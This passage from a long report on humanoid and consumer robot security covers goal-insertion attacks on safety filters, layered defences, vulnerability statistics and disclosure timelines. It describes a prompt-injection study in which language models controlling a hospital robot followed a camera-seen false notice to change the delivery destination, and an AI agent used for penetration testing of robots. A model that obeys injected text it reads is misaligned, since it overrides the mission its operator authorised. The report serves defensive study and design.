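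This shows that such attacks exist, but not how common they are, because the researchers could put the obstacle wherever it would cause a failure. The paper gives the clearance in the original, successful tasks as between 0.02 and 0.27 centimetres, which would mean the robot was already close to touching the obstacle. The unit may be a mistake, since the values would make more sense in metres.

In one case, the original task moved the right arm from below an obstacle to the left of it. The inserted goal first sent the arm to the right side. On its way back, the arm moved too fast for the SSA filter, which engaged before the collision but did not turn the arm away in time. Raising the escape rate stopped the attack, but raising it further let the attack work again. At the high setting, the part of the arm nearest the obstacle kept changing, for example from the wrist to the elbow. Some of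 these parts could not move away as fast as the filter required, so the filter found no permitted command.

The team then repeated one randomly chosen attack per filter on a real Unitree G1. All seven filters failed as they had in the simulation. These tests used only the upper body and one stationary obstacle, partly because a bad collision could have ruined a $50,000 robot, so they don't show what would happen if the G1 were walking or near moving people.

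### How many requests defeat a filter

To test how easily attacks can be found, the researchers collected scenarios in which they knew that at least one inserted goal worked. Their program, SIREN, tries a batch of goals in simulation, keeps those that come closest to a failure and concentrates the next batch around them. It ran 125 trials per scenario, which took about an hour. Its attacks succeeded in 3,277 trials (65.5%), compared with 1,760 (35.2%) for goals chosen at random. Starting the search near the obstacles did not help.

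The paper's figures don't all agree. The abstract says SIREN found three times as many attacks as its comparison method, but the body of the paper gives a ratio of 1.86 (3,277 against 1,760). The text counts 35 scenarios, while the results list 40. The percentages fit 40, because 40 scenarios with 125 trials each make 5,000 trials, and 3,277 is 65.5% of 5,000. An attack could succeed without a collision, since the researchers also counted a robot that got stuck as a failure.

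The result for random goals may matter more than SIREN's. In the test scenarios, which were chosen because they were vulnerable, about one in three arbitrary intermediate requests made the robot fail. A visitor could therefore cause a collision accidentally. The rate in ordinary use must be lower, but the researchers say they can't estimate it.

The researchers suggest that robots should not accept new tasks in the middle of scheduled ones, which would make the attack much harder but the robots somewhat less convenient. They regard this as a partial measure, because someone can still lead the robot into a position with no safe way out as long as its filter considers only the current moment. Filters that look ahead would address the cause, but the researchers say that building one that guarantees a safe way out is still an open research problem. They add that industry is still validating the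 filters they tested, which are not in humanoids' default software, so the work is a warning to makers who plan to adopt them rather than evidence of a flaw in robots already sold.

A filter is still worth having because it can stop the crude commands that a faulty or careless policy is most likely to produce. It is weaker against an intruder who controls the policy server. The study did not include such an intruder, who would have more freedom than the visitor in the hospital because they could choose every movement and watch the result through the robot's cameras. A ban on inserted tasks would not help, since the intruder would be writing the whole schedule. Someone who gains root access to the computer running the filter can also switch it off, much as Laflamme says an intruder could switch off the G1's collision detection.

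## Architectures that limit what an attacker can reach

A safety filter checks a command only after it has reached the robot. The manufacturer can block most hostile commands earlier, and can design the system so that an attacker who gets past one check gains control of one robot instead of a fleet. The layers below, described for a hypothetical company planning 10,000 new humanoids, roughly follow a command's path from the login to the motors.

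### A key for each robot

The factory gives each robot its own private key and stores it in a small security chip. The chip signs data with the key but has no function for reading it out, so someone who takes the robot apart can't simply copy it. A key from one robot doesn't work on another, unlike the shared keys that made Unitree's robots vulnerable to the Bluetooth attack UniPwn.

The signing chip costs little compared with the motors. Most of the cost is in registering 10,000 identities and cancelling them when robots are stolen or scrapped. These chips often take tens of milliseconds per signature, so the robot uses its key to open a connection and then switches to faster session keys.

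The chip can't check who is asking it to sign, so a buyer with root access to their own robot can use the chip to open a genuine connection and send their own messages through it. The researcher tokay0, who copied a certificate out of his Shark vacuum, could have sent messages through the vacuum itself instead. The server therefore has to limit what each robot's connection may do.

### From the connection to the permission

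Mutual TLS with verified certificates keeps out impostor servers and unregistered devices. Sabouri estimates that encryption adds 1 to 3 milliseconds per packet on small onboard computers, and that a new connection takes 100 to 150 milliseconds to set up. A humanoid walking at 1.5 metres per second covers up to 22 centimetres during that setup. Resuming an earlier session can take less than 10 milliseconds, so the robot should store the session data it needs to do so. Certificates also expire, so a robot stored in a warehouse for two years may be unable to connect to fetch a new one.

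The server then checks the ownership binding on every request, which stops an ordinary customer from accessing somebody else's robot by naming it. Each check requires a database lookup, so engineers often want to cache the result for a few minutes. A customer whose rental has just ended could then still open a session until the cached result expires. The check doesn't help if a thief has the owner's password.

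Narrow broker rules confine each robot's certificate to that robot's own topics. But some legitimate functions need access to many robots at once, such as a hotel screen that shows the battery level of its whole fleet. The maker has to give that function its own account, limited to reading battery levels in that hotel. Otherwise its credential would give access to every robot's topics.

Short-lived tokens limit how long an attacker can use a stolen token. A thief who steals a 24-hour token at a random moment can use it for 12 hours on average, compared with five minutes for a ten-minute token. If 10,000 apps renew their tokens every ten minutes, the server handles about 17 renewals per second, which is a light load. However, the app needs a longer-lived credential to renew the token, and malware on the phone can steal that instead.

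Permissions for viewing, steering, maintenance and updates should be separate. A technician may need motor logs and joint tests during a job, but not the bedroom camera. No customer or technician account should be able to install software, because anyone who can do so can gain every other permission. The main drawback is that staff who are often refused access ask for the administrator role, and a busy manager may give it to everyone.

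### Two people for one fleet

A few of the maker's employees need access to all 10,000 robots, for example to release an update. If five people can each do this alone, and each has a 2% chance of losing their credentials in a given year, the chance that at least one of the five does is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

If two team members must approve, an attacker needs credentials from at least two people, and the chance falls to about 0.4%, assuming the thefts are independent. If the whole team falls for one fake login page, the benefit largely disappears, so the approvers should use separate devices and preferably work in different departments.

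Two-party approval slows urgent repairs, especially at night. Designers can reduce the problem by letting any one person halt an update but requiring two to start or resume it. The robots should also verify both signatures themselves, because someone who controls the server can skip a check that only the server performs.

### Commands that the cloud cannot forge

In everything described since the login, the cloud makes the decisions, so whoever controls the cloud can make any decision they like. Signing commands on the operator's own device removes much of this power.

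Anna's phone creates a key pair and keeps the private key. When she presses a button on her robot's body, the phone gives the robot the public key. From then on, the phone signs each command together with the robot's serial number, a sequence number and the time. The broker and the cloud pass the message along, and the robot verifies the signature before it moves. An intruder in the cloud can still delay or drop Anna's commands but can't forge new ones or redirect hers to another robot.

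The protection depends on how the robot gets its list of accepted keys. If the cloud can add a public key, an intruder there can add their own and sign any command. Adding a key should therefore require either a press of the button or a signature from a phone the robot already accepts. If Anna loses her phone, she has to go to the robot to register another. Signing also doesn't protect against malware on the phone or a malicious update to the maker's app.

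### The acceptance rule

A signature proves who wrote a command but not when the robot received it, so a recorded command would still have a valid signature. The robot should accept a command only if all three conditions hold:

accept = valid signature AND sequence number > last accepted number AND arrival time − sending time ≤ 200 ms

Suppose the phone sends a command every 50 milliseconds. An attacker on the network records, delays and forges messages.

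| Command | Sent at | Arrives at | Age | Robot's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 0 ms | 60 ms | 60 ms | Accept |
| 43 | 100 ms | 170 ms | 70 ms | Accept, although 42 is missing |
| 42 | 50 ms | 180 ms | 130 ms | Refuse, because 43 has already arrived |
| 41, recorded copy | 0 ms | 190 ms | 190 ms | Refuse, because the number is too low |
| 900, forged | 195 ms | 210 ms | 15 ms | Refuse, because the signature is wrong |
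| 44, held back | 150 ms | 400 ms | 250 ms | Refuse, because it is too old |

The copy of command 41 is less than 200 milliseconds old, so the age limit alone would not block it. Command 44 has a new number, so only the age limit blocks it. The robot must not store 900, the number in the forged message, as the last command number, or it would refuse about the next 850 commands from Anna.

*Location-Independent Robot-Assisted Finishing Using Digital Twins and Extended Reality* (2026) describes an industrial robot that an operator controls from a web browser through an MQTT broker. Each command carries a sequence number and a timestamp so the robot's side can reject stale ones. The designers treat the browser as untrusted because any program that can publish on the command topic can request motion. Such a program could also forge a fresh number and timestamp, so a signature must cover both.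 The robot's controller separately refuses movements that exceed its joint limits or leave a fixed safe volume. Most of the system's delay came from how often the controller checked for new commands, not from the broker.

### Clock error

The robot calculates a command's age from its own clock and the phone's. If the robot's clock is 50 milliseconds slow, a command that took 240 milliseconds appears to have taken 190, and the robot accepts it. The robot refuses a command that took 160 milliseconds if its clock is 50 milliseconds fast, because the command appears to have taken 210. With clock errors of this size, the effective limit can be anywhere from 150 to 250 milliseconds when the robot's limit is set at 200. A designer who wants no command older than 200 milliseconds to pass must set the limit at 150, and the robot will then sometimes refuse commands that took just over 100.

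Ordinary quartz clocks gain or lose about 20 millionths of a second every second. Two clocks that drift in opposite directions are 50 milliseconds apart after about 21 minutes, so they need to synchronise every few minutes. An on-path attacker who delays the time messages in one direction can shift the robot's clock by half the added delay, so these messages need protection too.

The robot should also refuse commands timestamped more than perhaps 50 milliseconds ahead of its own clock. Otherwise, if Anna's phone is an hour fast, each command it signs would look fresh for more than an hour, and an attacker could hold back the last command of the day and deliver it 40 minutes later.

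To avoid comparing clocks, the robot can attach a random number to each video frame, much like the numbered pictures sent to a policy server. The phone includes the latest number in the command it signs. The robot then measures the round trip, so the time limit has to be higher, but it can also detect an attacker who delays the video.

### Lost packets

Under the rule, lost commands aren't resent, which suits walking commands because each one replaces the last. If the network loses 2% of packets at random, four in a row go missing about once in 87 hours, leaving a 250-millisecond gap that would trigger a 200-millisecond watchdog. At 10% loss, this would happen about seven times an hour. Wi-Fi tends to lose packets in bursts, so the real figures will be worse.

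Resending lost commands would make walking worse, because a command that arrives on the second try may already be too old. Gambo, Islam and colleagues (2026) compared the two delivery modes of DDS in a prototype for hospital monitoring, described in *Real-Time Patient Monitoring with Heterogeneous Systems Using DDS-Based Communication*. The reliable mode, which resends lost messages, lost none in their tests but added delay. The best-effort mode was faster but could lose data. A controller could send walking commands with best-effort delivery and keep repeating a stop command, with a new number each time, until the robot confirms it.

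Small messages also help. *Probabilistic Latency Analysis of the Data Distribution Service in ROS 2* (2025) models how lost packets delay DDS messages in reliable mode, and its predictions matched measured delays to within 1.82% on average over 270 test scenarios. It recommends keeping a message within one network packet, or at most five, although the model leaves out congestion. A signature in Ed25519, a common scheme, takes 64 bytes and fits easily. A signature in the smallest version of ML-DSA, a newer scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, takes 2,420 bytes, more than an ordinary 1,500-byte packet holds. If a command is split across two packets, losing either one loses the command, so 2% packet loss becomes about 4% command loss.

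### Signing a task instead of each movement

A phone can't sign movements that a policy server or a language model chooses on its own. The operator can instead sign the limits of a task, and the robot can check each proposed action against them. Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) propose such a design in *AuthGuard-R*. In their example, a hospital robot may carry one medicine package from the pharmacy to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30, without entering offices or recording video. On the way, its camera picks up a notice saying that Station 101 is closed and that packages should go to Station 103. A collision filter would allow the route to 103 because it is safe, but the operator signed only for delivery to 101.

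The signed mission specifies the robot, the permitted actions, objects and areas, and an expiry time. It can also require approval from several people. The robot labels each piece of information with its source, and text from a camera can never change the destination. If a notice seen by the camera is genuine, the robot still has to ask the operator for a new mission, which takes time.

The researchers tested injected instructions on two language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B. In 240 trials, the models followed the false instruction 109 times, and the check rejected all 109 resulting actions. This is encouraging, but the design nearly guarantees it because the check compares fixed fields and ignores the model's reasoning. The preliminary tests used neither a robot nor a full simulator, so they did not cover location errors, which could make a robot mistake one room for another.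 The check also offers little protection if the operator signs a mission that allows the robot to go "anywhere in the building".

Missions last for hours, so the 200-millisecond age limit can't prevent a replay. The robot has to record each mission's number in permanent storage before starting the mission. If the robot kept the number only in working memory, a crash would erase it, and an attacker could run the same mission again until the mission expired.

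### Security on the robot's internal bus

DDS Security, an optional extension of DDS, gives each program a certificate and a signed list of the topics it may publish to or read, and it encrypts the messages. Researchers joined the network of a Go2 robot dog and sent it a program, and these controls prevent a stranger from doing that. ROS 2, a widely used open-source framework for robot software, sends its messages over DDS and provides tools for DDS Security under the name SROS 2.

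Protecting messages delays them by an amount that depends on the method. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) reports average delays over a million messages between ROS 2 programs. Messages took 1.55 times as long with DDS Security as without protection, 3.06 times as long with a VPN (an encrypted tunnel between computers), and 4.19 times as long with both. If an unprotected message takes 0.3 milliseconds, the protected ones would take about 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3 milliseconds. These delays fit within a 20-millisecond balance cycle, but 1.3 milliseconds would use most of a 2-millisecond one.

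*Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2* (2018) found the opposite order. On a wired network, SROS 2 almost doubled the delay in some cases, and a VPN usually performed better. The software has changed a lot since 2018, and encryption delay grows with message size, so the two tests may have measured different conditions. A maker would have to repeat the tests on its own robot and look at the slowest messages as well as the average, because a robot can fall after one late command. Surve and colleagues describe an experiment in which tiny timing disturbances made the balance loop of the small humanoid ROBOTIS OP3 miss its deadlines, and the robot fell.

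DDS Security often stays switched off simply because someone has to set up a certificate authority, write permissions for each program and replace certificates before they expire. Sabouri writes that many laboratories postpone these jobs and never do them.

Surve and colleagues report that Lauser and colleagues found a replay weakness in DDS Security's encryption protocol, so movement commands should carry their own sequence numbers. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) notes that these protections cover a message once it enters the communication system but can't establish whether its data is true. A hijacked camera program can publish a false picture under its own valid certificate. The bridge that let strangers on the local network into the G1 EDU would also have had a valid certificate, so DDS Security would have helped only if the bridge's topic list had been short.

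### Separating the motion computer

A robot with two computers can run all the software that connects to a network on one and all the software that moves the body on the other. A small gateway between them passes only a few kinds of message, such as a walking speed below one metre per second or a number selecting one of ten gestures. An intruder on the networked computer could still watch through its camera and make the robot walk slowly, but could not drive the motors directly or switch off the balance software.

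The G1 EDU has the two computers but lacks this separation. Bluetooth setup, Wi-Fi and the chat program would have to move off the motion computer. This change belongs in the next hardware design, and it adds cost and a little delay.

An owner can sometimes add a barrier to a finished robot. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* reports fitting an off-the-shelf firewall inside a wheeled transport robot from Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR), between its main computer and its safety controller. The firewall closed off a flaw without any change to the robot's software. A humanoid has less room inside for such a device, and installing one may void the warranty.

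Makers can also reduce flaws in the networked programs by writing them in Rust, a programming language that largely prevents memory errors like the one in the G1's Bluetooth software. Rewriting vision and balance-related software for the small humanoid NAO in Rust increased processor time by about 6%, according to Surve and colleagues.

### Segmenting the building's network

Network segmentation divides a building's network into parts and controls the traffic between them. The owner puts the robots on their own part, where they can reach only the operator's station and the maker's servers, not each other or the office computers. This would have kept an attacker who entered a Go1 through its tunnel out of the rest of a university's network. Sabouri rates segmentation as standard practice that needs no changes for robots. However, phone apps that look for the robot on the local Wi-Fi may stop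 working, and segmentation does not block attacks over Bluetooth, over the G1's radio remote or through the maker's permitted servers.

The same firewall can measure traffic volume without decrypting the data, and a live camera feed would be easy to distinguish from the G1's usual status reports. Recorded Future recommends segmenting the network, monitoring outbound traffic, and preparing a plan to remove the robots in an emergency.

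### Intrusion detection

Detection software looks for abnormal messages or behaviour. Soriano and colleagues tested such a system on TIAGo, a wheeled service robot. According to Surve and colleagues, it used fixed rules to recognise forbidden subscriptions and commands, and reacted within about 0.8 to 1.2 seconds. That is fast enough to cut off most of a stolen video stream, but in that time a humanoid walking at 1.5 metres per second would cover up to 1.8 metres.

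Systems that learn what normal traffic looks like also raise false alarms. Sabouri lists one for ROS 2 with 97.1% accuracy and a false-alarm rate of 1.8%. If it judged each second of a robot's traffic separately and caught 97% of the seconds containing an attack, then on a day with one minute of attack it would raise about 58 correct alarms and 1,550 false ones. Fewer than 4% of the alarms would be real, and nobody would read them all. Grouping alarms helps. Raising one only after several suspicious seconds in a row also helps, but it slows the reaction.

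According to Sabouri, there is no public dataset of legged robots' traffic for training attack-detection systems. A walking robot sends regular bursts of traffic with each step, which a system trained on other machines might misclassify as an attack.

### Operating without the cloud

The most radical option is to keep the robot off the internet and run the services it needs on a computer in the building. Nobody can then reach the robot from elsewhere through an account, a stolen tunnel key or the maker's remote access. A local policy server also responds with less delay. However, the owner has to buy and maintain that computer, provide a local time source for the robot's clock, carry updates to the robot by hand and do without the largest language models.

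Local-only operation leaves the robot's radios working, so it suits a fenced factory with trained staff better than a shop where anyone can walk up to the machine.

### What researchers have tried on robots

| Defence | Platform | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted links, a key for each robot | Spot, robot dog | In commercial use |
| Control that tolerates delay | Four-legged robot | Stable with delays up to 500 ms |
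| Firewall in front of the safety controller | MiR, wheeled transport robot | Closed off a flaw without new software |
| Firewall for individual ROS topics | TurtleBot3, small wheeled robot | Blocked forged traffic |
| Rule-based intrusion prevention | TIAGo, wheeled service robot | Reacted in 0.8 to 1.2 s |
| Monitor that aborts altered task scripts | R1, humanoid upper body on wheels | Reacted in under 4 ms |
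| Rewriting software in Rust | NAO, small humanoid | About 6% more processor time |
| Signed missions | None, two language models | Rejected 109 of 109 false actions |

Only the last two robots in the table, R1 and NAO, are humanoids, and neither test concerned the network. Surve and colleagues discuss DDS Security and intrusion detection for humanoids only as measures that makers could adopt. No trial of signed commands or the gateway between two computers on a walking humanoid appears to have been published. The delay-tolerant control comes from a team that took third place in the ANA Avatar XPRIZE, a competition for remotely operated robots. It limits the energy that late signals can put into the robot, which may make the robot feel sluggish to the operator.

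Surve and colleagues also tried to measure how well whole robots are protected. From 89 studies, they collected 39 attacks and 35 defences and sorted them into seven layers, from the hardware to conversation with people. For each robot, they multiply a defence's estimated strength against an attack by how fully the maker has implemented it. A strong defence (0.75) that is half implemented (0.5) counts as 0.375. If a second defence counts as 0.5, the two together stop

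1 − (1 − 0.375) × (1 − 0.5) ≈ 69%

of the attack. The final score averages these results over all applicable attacks and gives more weight to likely and harmful ones. Agility Robotics' Digit scored 79.5%, the G1 EDU 48.9% and SoftBank's Pepper 39.9%.

The scores are not enough to decide a purchase. The researchers worked from datasheets and official documentation, so a maker that documents more protections may score higher than one that has them but doesn't publish them. The stated uncertainty of about three to four points comes from varying the estimates by 25% and doesn't cover undiscovered flaws. The formula also treats the defences as independent, although an intruder with root access may switch off several at once. The researchers warn against ranking robots with different abilities, because a simpler robot can score well by lacking the parts that attackers target. Mayoral-Vilches objects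 more broadly that there have been too few real attacks to build such a framework on, and that taking robots apart reveals flaws no model predicts. The later discoveries on the G1 support him, but the seven layers are still a useful checklist for designers.

### Which layer would have stopped which case

The table follows the order of the earlier sections. Most of its judgements are inferences from published descriptions, but the one on UniBLEed is based on Unitree's repair.

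| Case | Layer that would have stopped it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| UniBLEed, G1 EDU | Ownership check on every request | A stolen owner's password |
| Cloud takeover claimed at 39C3, G1 | Probably the same check | A spoken command from nearby |
| Shark and DJI Romo vacuums | Narrow broker rules | The attacker's own vacuum |
| Go1 tunnel | A separate credential per robot, for sessions the owner opens | Factory passwords on the local network |
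| G1 status reports | Firewall or local-only operation | Updates stop as well |
| Unitree update files | Signed updates | A stolen signing key |
| Camera video of the A1 robot dog | Login and verified TLS | Delayed or dropped video |
| Skipped certificate check, G1 | Verified certificates | An intruder on the real server |
| Vision 60, no login | Login checked by the robot | A stolen password |
| Vision 60, hidden second session | A login for each user, with separate viewing and steering rights | A stolen operator's login |
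| Vision 60, operator locked out | Signed and numbered commands | A blocked link |
| G1 radio remote | Signed and numbered commands, on new hardware | Jamming |
| UniPwn, several Unitree models | A unique key per robot | Command injection by an authorised user |
| Program sent over DDS, Go2 | DDS Security | The same flaw through the phone app |
| File upload to the chat program, G1 EDU | Login on the bridge | The same flaw for a logged-in user |
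| Spoken takeover, Unitree humanoid | Chat program kept off the motion computer | Gestures the chat program may request |
| LeRobot policy server | Mutual TLS | A hijacked robot that attacks the server |
| Eilik toy robots | Login and permission check on settings | A stolen administrator account |
| Goal insertion against safety filters, G1 | Signed mission that allows no added tasks | Unsafe positions within the mission |
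| Intruder with root access to the robot | No single layer | See below |
| Hostile manufacturer | No single layer | See below |

An intruder with root access to the motion computer can bypass checks on signatures, message ages and permissions by changing the software that performs them. The other layers can still confine the damage to one robot. The security chip prevents the intruder from copying its key, narrow broker rules stop the robot's connection from reaching other robots, and network segmentation stops it from reaching the office network. Secure boot can remove a planted program at the next restart, but it doesn't fix the flaw that let the program in. Someone nearby still needs a switch that cuts the robot's power.

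A hostile manufacturer is harder to contain, because it writes the software that performs the checks and holds the key that signs updates. The owner can require their own approval before an update installs, but few owners could tell a harmful update from a good one. If robots refused any update whose fingerprint was not on a public list, it would be harder for the maker to secretly send a special version to one customer, but the maker also writes the code that does the refusing. The firewall, the choice of rooms the robot may enter and the power switch are the dependable limits, because the owner controls them from outside the robot.

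## How common the flaws are, how they get fixed and what the rules require

Nobody has measured what share of humanoid robots have flaws like these. The closest figures come from a public database of known weaknesses in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened it on 2 December 2026.

### What the database counts

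Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the group's first analysis, which covers data up to 16 November 2026.

| Records | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All records: attack possible over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
| All records: attacker must touch the hardware | 8 of 1,134 | 0.7% |
| Robots only: attack over a network, with no login and no action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
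| Robots only: confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robots only: possible serious effects on physical safety | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

The 229 records not counted in the first two rows presumably describe flaws that are useful only to someone who can already run a program on the machine, like the fault in the G1's camera software.

The 167 robot flaws that need no login are not necessarily reachable from the internet. Universal Robots, which makes factory robot arms, had such a flaw in 2026, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. According to TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot*, the company replied that its products are not meant to be reachable from the internet and that corporate firewalls normally block such access. An attacker would usually have to get into the factory's network first.

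The database has confirmed evidence of a fix for 90% of the flaws in AI software, compared with half of those in robots. Part of this gap may exist because developers of AI software usually list their corrections in public release notes, while a robot maker can send out new firmware without saying what it changed. The 128 robot flaws without confirmed evidence of a fix therefore include both unfixed flaws and flaws that were fixed without an announcement. The count also doesn't measure how many owners have installed a fix.

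The group is not entirely independent. Its profile on CTFtime, a website that lists hacking contests, names researchers from the security firm VicOne as its organisers. VicOne sells protection for robots and, under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, can assign CVE numbers to flaws in them. This is no reason to doubt the network figures, but the count of 81 flaws with possible physical effects depends more on judgement. The group itself stresses that this count is its own analysis and that nobody has proved such attacks.

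### What a count of flaws cannot show

Each vulnerability record describes a flaw that may affect anywhere from one machine to millions. The broad certificates in Shark's vacuums were one flaw that exposed several hundred thousand machines. A flaw in a laboratory robot of which ten exist also counts as one.

The CVE database probably under-represents flaws in makers' clouds. When a maker fixes its own server, customers have nothing to install, so the maker has little reason to publish a record. SharkNinja questioned whether its flaw deserved a CVE number, and the public records of UniBLEed leave out the server's part. A search for cloud permission flaws in humanoids could therefore return almost nothing, but that would not show that such flaws are rare.

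Totals for robot flaws depend heavily on what is counted. In a 2026 press release, VicOne counted just over 20 public security incidents and disclosures in robots and similar AI-driven machines over 18 months. The community database that VicOne helped build has 255 robot records. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, from Alias Robotics, describes an older collection that had more than 280 flaws when it opened.

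Testing effort matters even more. Suppose a tester finds 5% of a robot's remaining flaws each week. Maker A's robot has 40 flaws and gets 30 weeks of testing, while maker B's has 100 flaws and gets two weeks:

A: 40 × (1 − 0.95³⁰) ≈ 31 flaws found

B: 100 × (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 10 flaws found

Maker B's robot has two and a half times as many flaws but a third as many public records. Real testers don't work at a constant rate, but the bias goes in the same direction whenever one product gets much more attention than another.

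### Why the findings concentrate on Unitree

Unitree is in the position of maker A. Researchers can order its robots, and individuals can afford them. Laflamme and Ruikai Peng bought their Go2 with their own money, added a $400 controller and worked on it for seven days in Peng's home. Humanoids cost more, but many laboratories already own one. ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck*, a report from a robotics conference in Austin, describes researchers at universities and AI companies as the main customers of Chinese robot makers, so the people most able to take a robot apart are also the most likely to have a Unitree.

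Other makers mostly supply humanoids to a few companies under contracts that may well forbid taking the machines apart. Testing a cloud service is even harder, because a researcher usually has to obtain two robots.

Researchers who have tested other makers' robots have usually found flaws too. IOActive (2026), a security company, reports that in 2017 its researchers examined more than a dozen robots and found nearly 50 vulnerabilities. The makers included Universal Robots as well as SoftBank and UBTECH, which both made humanoids. Those tests are nine years old and the researchers chose their targets, so the figure is weak evidence about the same companies' products today. Still, the findings suggest that Unitree is not the only maker whose robots have had security flaws.

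A buyer therefore learns very little from comparing a G1 with a rival that has no published flaws. The rival may be safer, or nobody outside the company may have looked for flaws. An independent test of the rival's cloud would be more useful evidence if it included an attempt to reach one customer's robot from another customer's account.

### Three consumer robots and an AI agent

In *Hacking Consumer Robots in the AI Era* (March 2026), Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues extended the search for flaws to three makers that had received little attention. They used CAI, an open-source AI agent for security testing, on a Hookii lawnmower, a Hypershell exoskeleton (a motorised frame that helps its wearer walk) and a HOBOT window-cleaning robot. None of these is a humanoid, but all have the radio and cloud connections discussed here.

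The researchers gave the agent only the product's name. It looked for network and radio connections, tested them for weaknesses and wrote programs to confirm what it had found. A person supervised and stepped in when a test was about to reach a company's live servers. The agent found 38 vulnerabilities, 30 of which the researchers rated high or critical.

| Robot | Vulnerabilities | Main problem on the cloud or radio link |
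|---|---|---|
| Hookii lawnmower | 9 | Same broker login in every robot, and the broker's administrator password never changed from the default |
| Hypershell exoskeleton | 12 | No check on who connects over Bluetooth, and a server that gave out owners' details |
| HOBOT window cleaner | 17 | No check on who connects over Bluetooth, and robot firmware without a signature |

The researchers could list 267 connected lawnmowers through Hookii's broker and confirmed that they could publish commands to any of them. The lawnmowers sent their position unencrypted every 30 seconds. Each also had its own mobile modem, so blocking it at the home router would not have stopped all of its traffic. The broker showed that at least one outside client had downloaded about 725 megabytes over 49 days. The paper does not identify this client, which could have been an intruder or one of the company's own tools.

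The Hypershell case closely resembles UniBLEed. The exoskeleton's app uses a secret for Bluetooth pairing, and the company's server returned a device's secret to any logged-in user who queried that device. Because a different company left out the same ownership check for a different kind of machine, this is probably the best public evidence that the mistake is common.

The flaws might cause injuries. Someone within Bluetooth range of the window cleaner might switch off the suction that holds it to the glass, though the researchers did not report doing this. They also suspected a fault that could reverse the exoskeleton's motors, but did not confirm it.

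### How much skill an attacker still needs

The paper's evidence supports a more modest claim than the one in its abstract, that tests like these once took months of specialised work and AI has made them available to anyone. The researchers estimate that the agent was three to five times faster than experts, but say they did not measure the times under controlled conditions. The only human comparison they describe is an outside team that examined the exoskeleton and got similar results in about five hours. Saving a few hours matters to a company that tests robots for a living, but it is much less than the months described in the abstract.

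The study also had no beginners. Its operators included people with years of experience hacking robots, among them Laflamme and Peng, and an expert supervisor notices when an agent is stuck or mistaken. Alias Robotics, which employs the lead researchers, makes the agent, so it benefits if readers find the results impressive. Testing the claim about "anyone" would require giving the same tool to people without security training and seeing how far they got.

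Other cases offer some evidence that AI tools help find such flaws. Sammy Azdoufal used an AI coding assistant to work out how his DJI vacuum communicates, which led him to almost 7,000 others. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports a test in which Anthropic's Claude models, given a program's code without hints, found 11 of 21 known historical bugs. Attackers rarely have a robot's source code, but reading unfamiliar code and protocols takes up much of the time in this kind of work, and the tools help most with that.

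AI helps less with the physical part of an attack. Someone still had to open a Shark vacuum to copy its certificate, and someone had to record the G1's radio signals with suitable equipment. Exploiting a flaw in a cloud service takes hardly any physical work, because the attacker needs an account, a copy of the app and patience. AI has therefore probably lowered the skill needed to find missing permission checks more than the skill needed for radio or hardware attacks.

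Makers can use the same tools, and they have the advantage of the source code. *Found, but not fixed* (2026), an invidis article about digital signs, reports that the German router maker Fritz! ran AI models over its own operating system and got about 5,000 findings. Sorting such findings takes a lot of work. In a comparison the article cites, three AI models had only one result in common out of 121, and the share rated high or critical fell from 45% to 26% after people checked them. Repair is even slower. By early November 2026, software projects had fixed only about 600 of the more than 5,000 vulnerabilities that Anthropic had reported to them. A small robot maker could easily find more weaknesses in its own products than its engineers can fix.

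### How Unitree handled reports in 2025 and 2026

Unitree's record shows how much repair times can vary within one company.

| Flaw | Found or reported | Repaired | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go1 tunnel | 2 December 2023 | 24 March 2025 | Almost 16 months |
| UniPwn, several models | 14 May 2025 | Not by 7 October 2025 | More than 4 months |
| Program sent over DDS, Go2 | Late October 2025 | 24 February 2026 | About 4 months |
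| UniBLEed, server | May 2026 | Between 1 July and 6 August 2026 | 1 to 3 months |
| UniBLEed, robot | May 2026 | 1 September 2026, reportedly | 3 to 4 months |

Unitree closed the Go1 tunnel only after publication and stopped answering the researchers during the UniPwn case. It cooperated in the later cases and fixed its server before the UniBLEed details came out.

This looks like a real improvement, but the sample is small. Laflamme made both of the later reports, and a company may respond better to a researcher it already knows than to a stranger. The repair times also aren't fully comparable, since Unitree made one of the repairs on its own server.

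This better record also leaves out several problems, including the forgeable update files, the skipped certificate check and the cloud takeover claimed at 39C3.

Details of UniBLEed were public for five days before the corrected firmware came out. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security recently measured eight days between a vulnerability's publication and its exploitation, according to invidis. That figure covers software in general, and attackers have far more reason to hurry with an office program than with a G1. Still, an owner who updates a robot monthly would be too slow by that measure.

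Researchers often give companies a deadline for fixing vulnerabilities. Alias Robotics allows 90 days for new ones, after which it may publish whether or not a fix exists. Unitree missed that limit in the first three cases in the table, as did SharkNinja, which took 141 days from first contact. DJI took about two weeks. INCIBE's advisory on the Vision 60 still listed no solution after more than four months.

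The Universal Robots case is an example of the usual procedure working. Vera Mens of the security company Claroty reported the flaw through two American coordinating bodies, the government agency CISA and the CERT Coordination Center. They pass reports to makers and help both sides agree on a publication date. TechRadar reports that a corrected version was available when the details came out, although every factory still had to install it. A coordinator can also help when a maker ignores a researcher's messages, because the maker may be less willing to ignore an official body.

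### What European law requires of the cloud and the link

In all of these cases, the maker decided whether and when to fix the flaw. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, changes this for products sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. It is binding and takes effect in stages.

The act treats a maker's cloud service as part of the product if the maker is responsible for its software and the product would lose one of its functions without it. A server that releases the key for a robot's Wi-Fi setup would almost certainly qualify. The maker has to assess the risks and, where they apply, meet a list of requirements. Several bear directly on cloud access and links:

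- protect the product from unauthorised access, for example through authentication and access management;
- protect stored and transmitted data, for example by encrypting it, and protect commands and programs from tampering;
- collect only the data that the product needs;
- sell no product with a known exploitable vulnerability, and distribute security updates in a secure way.

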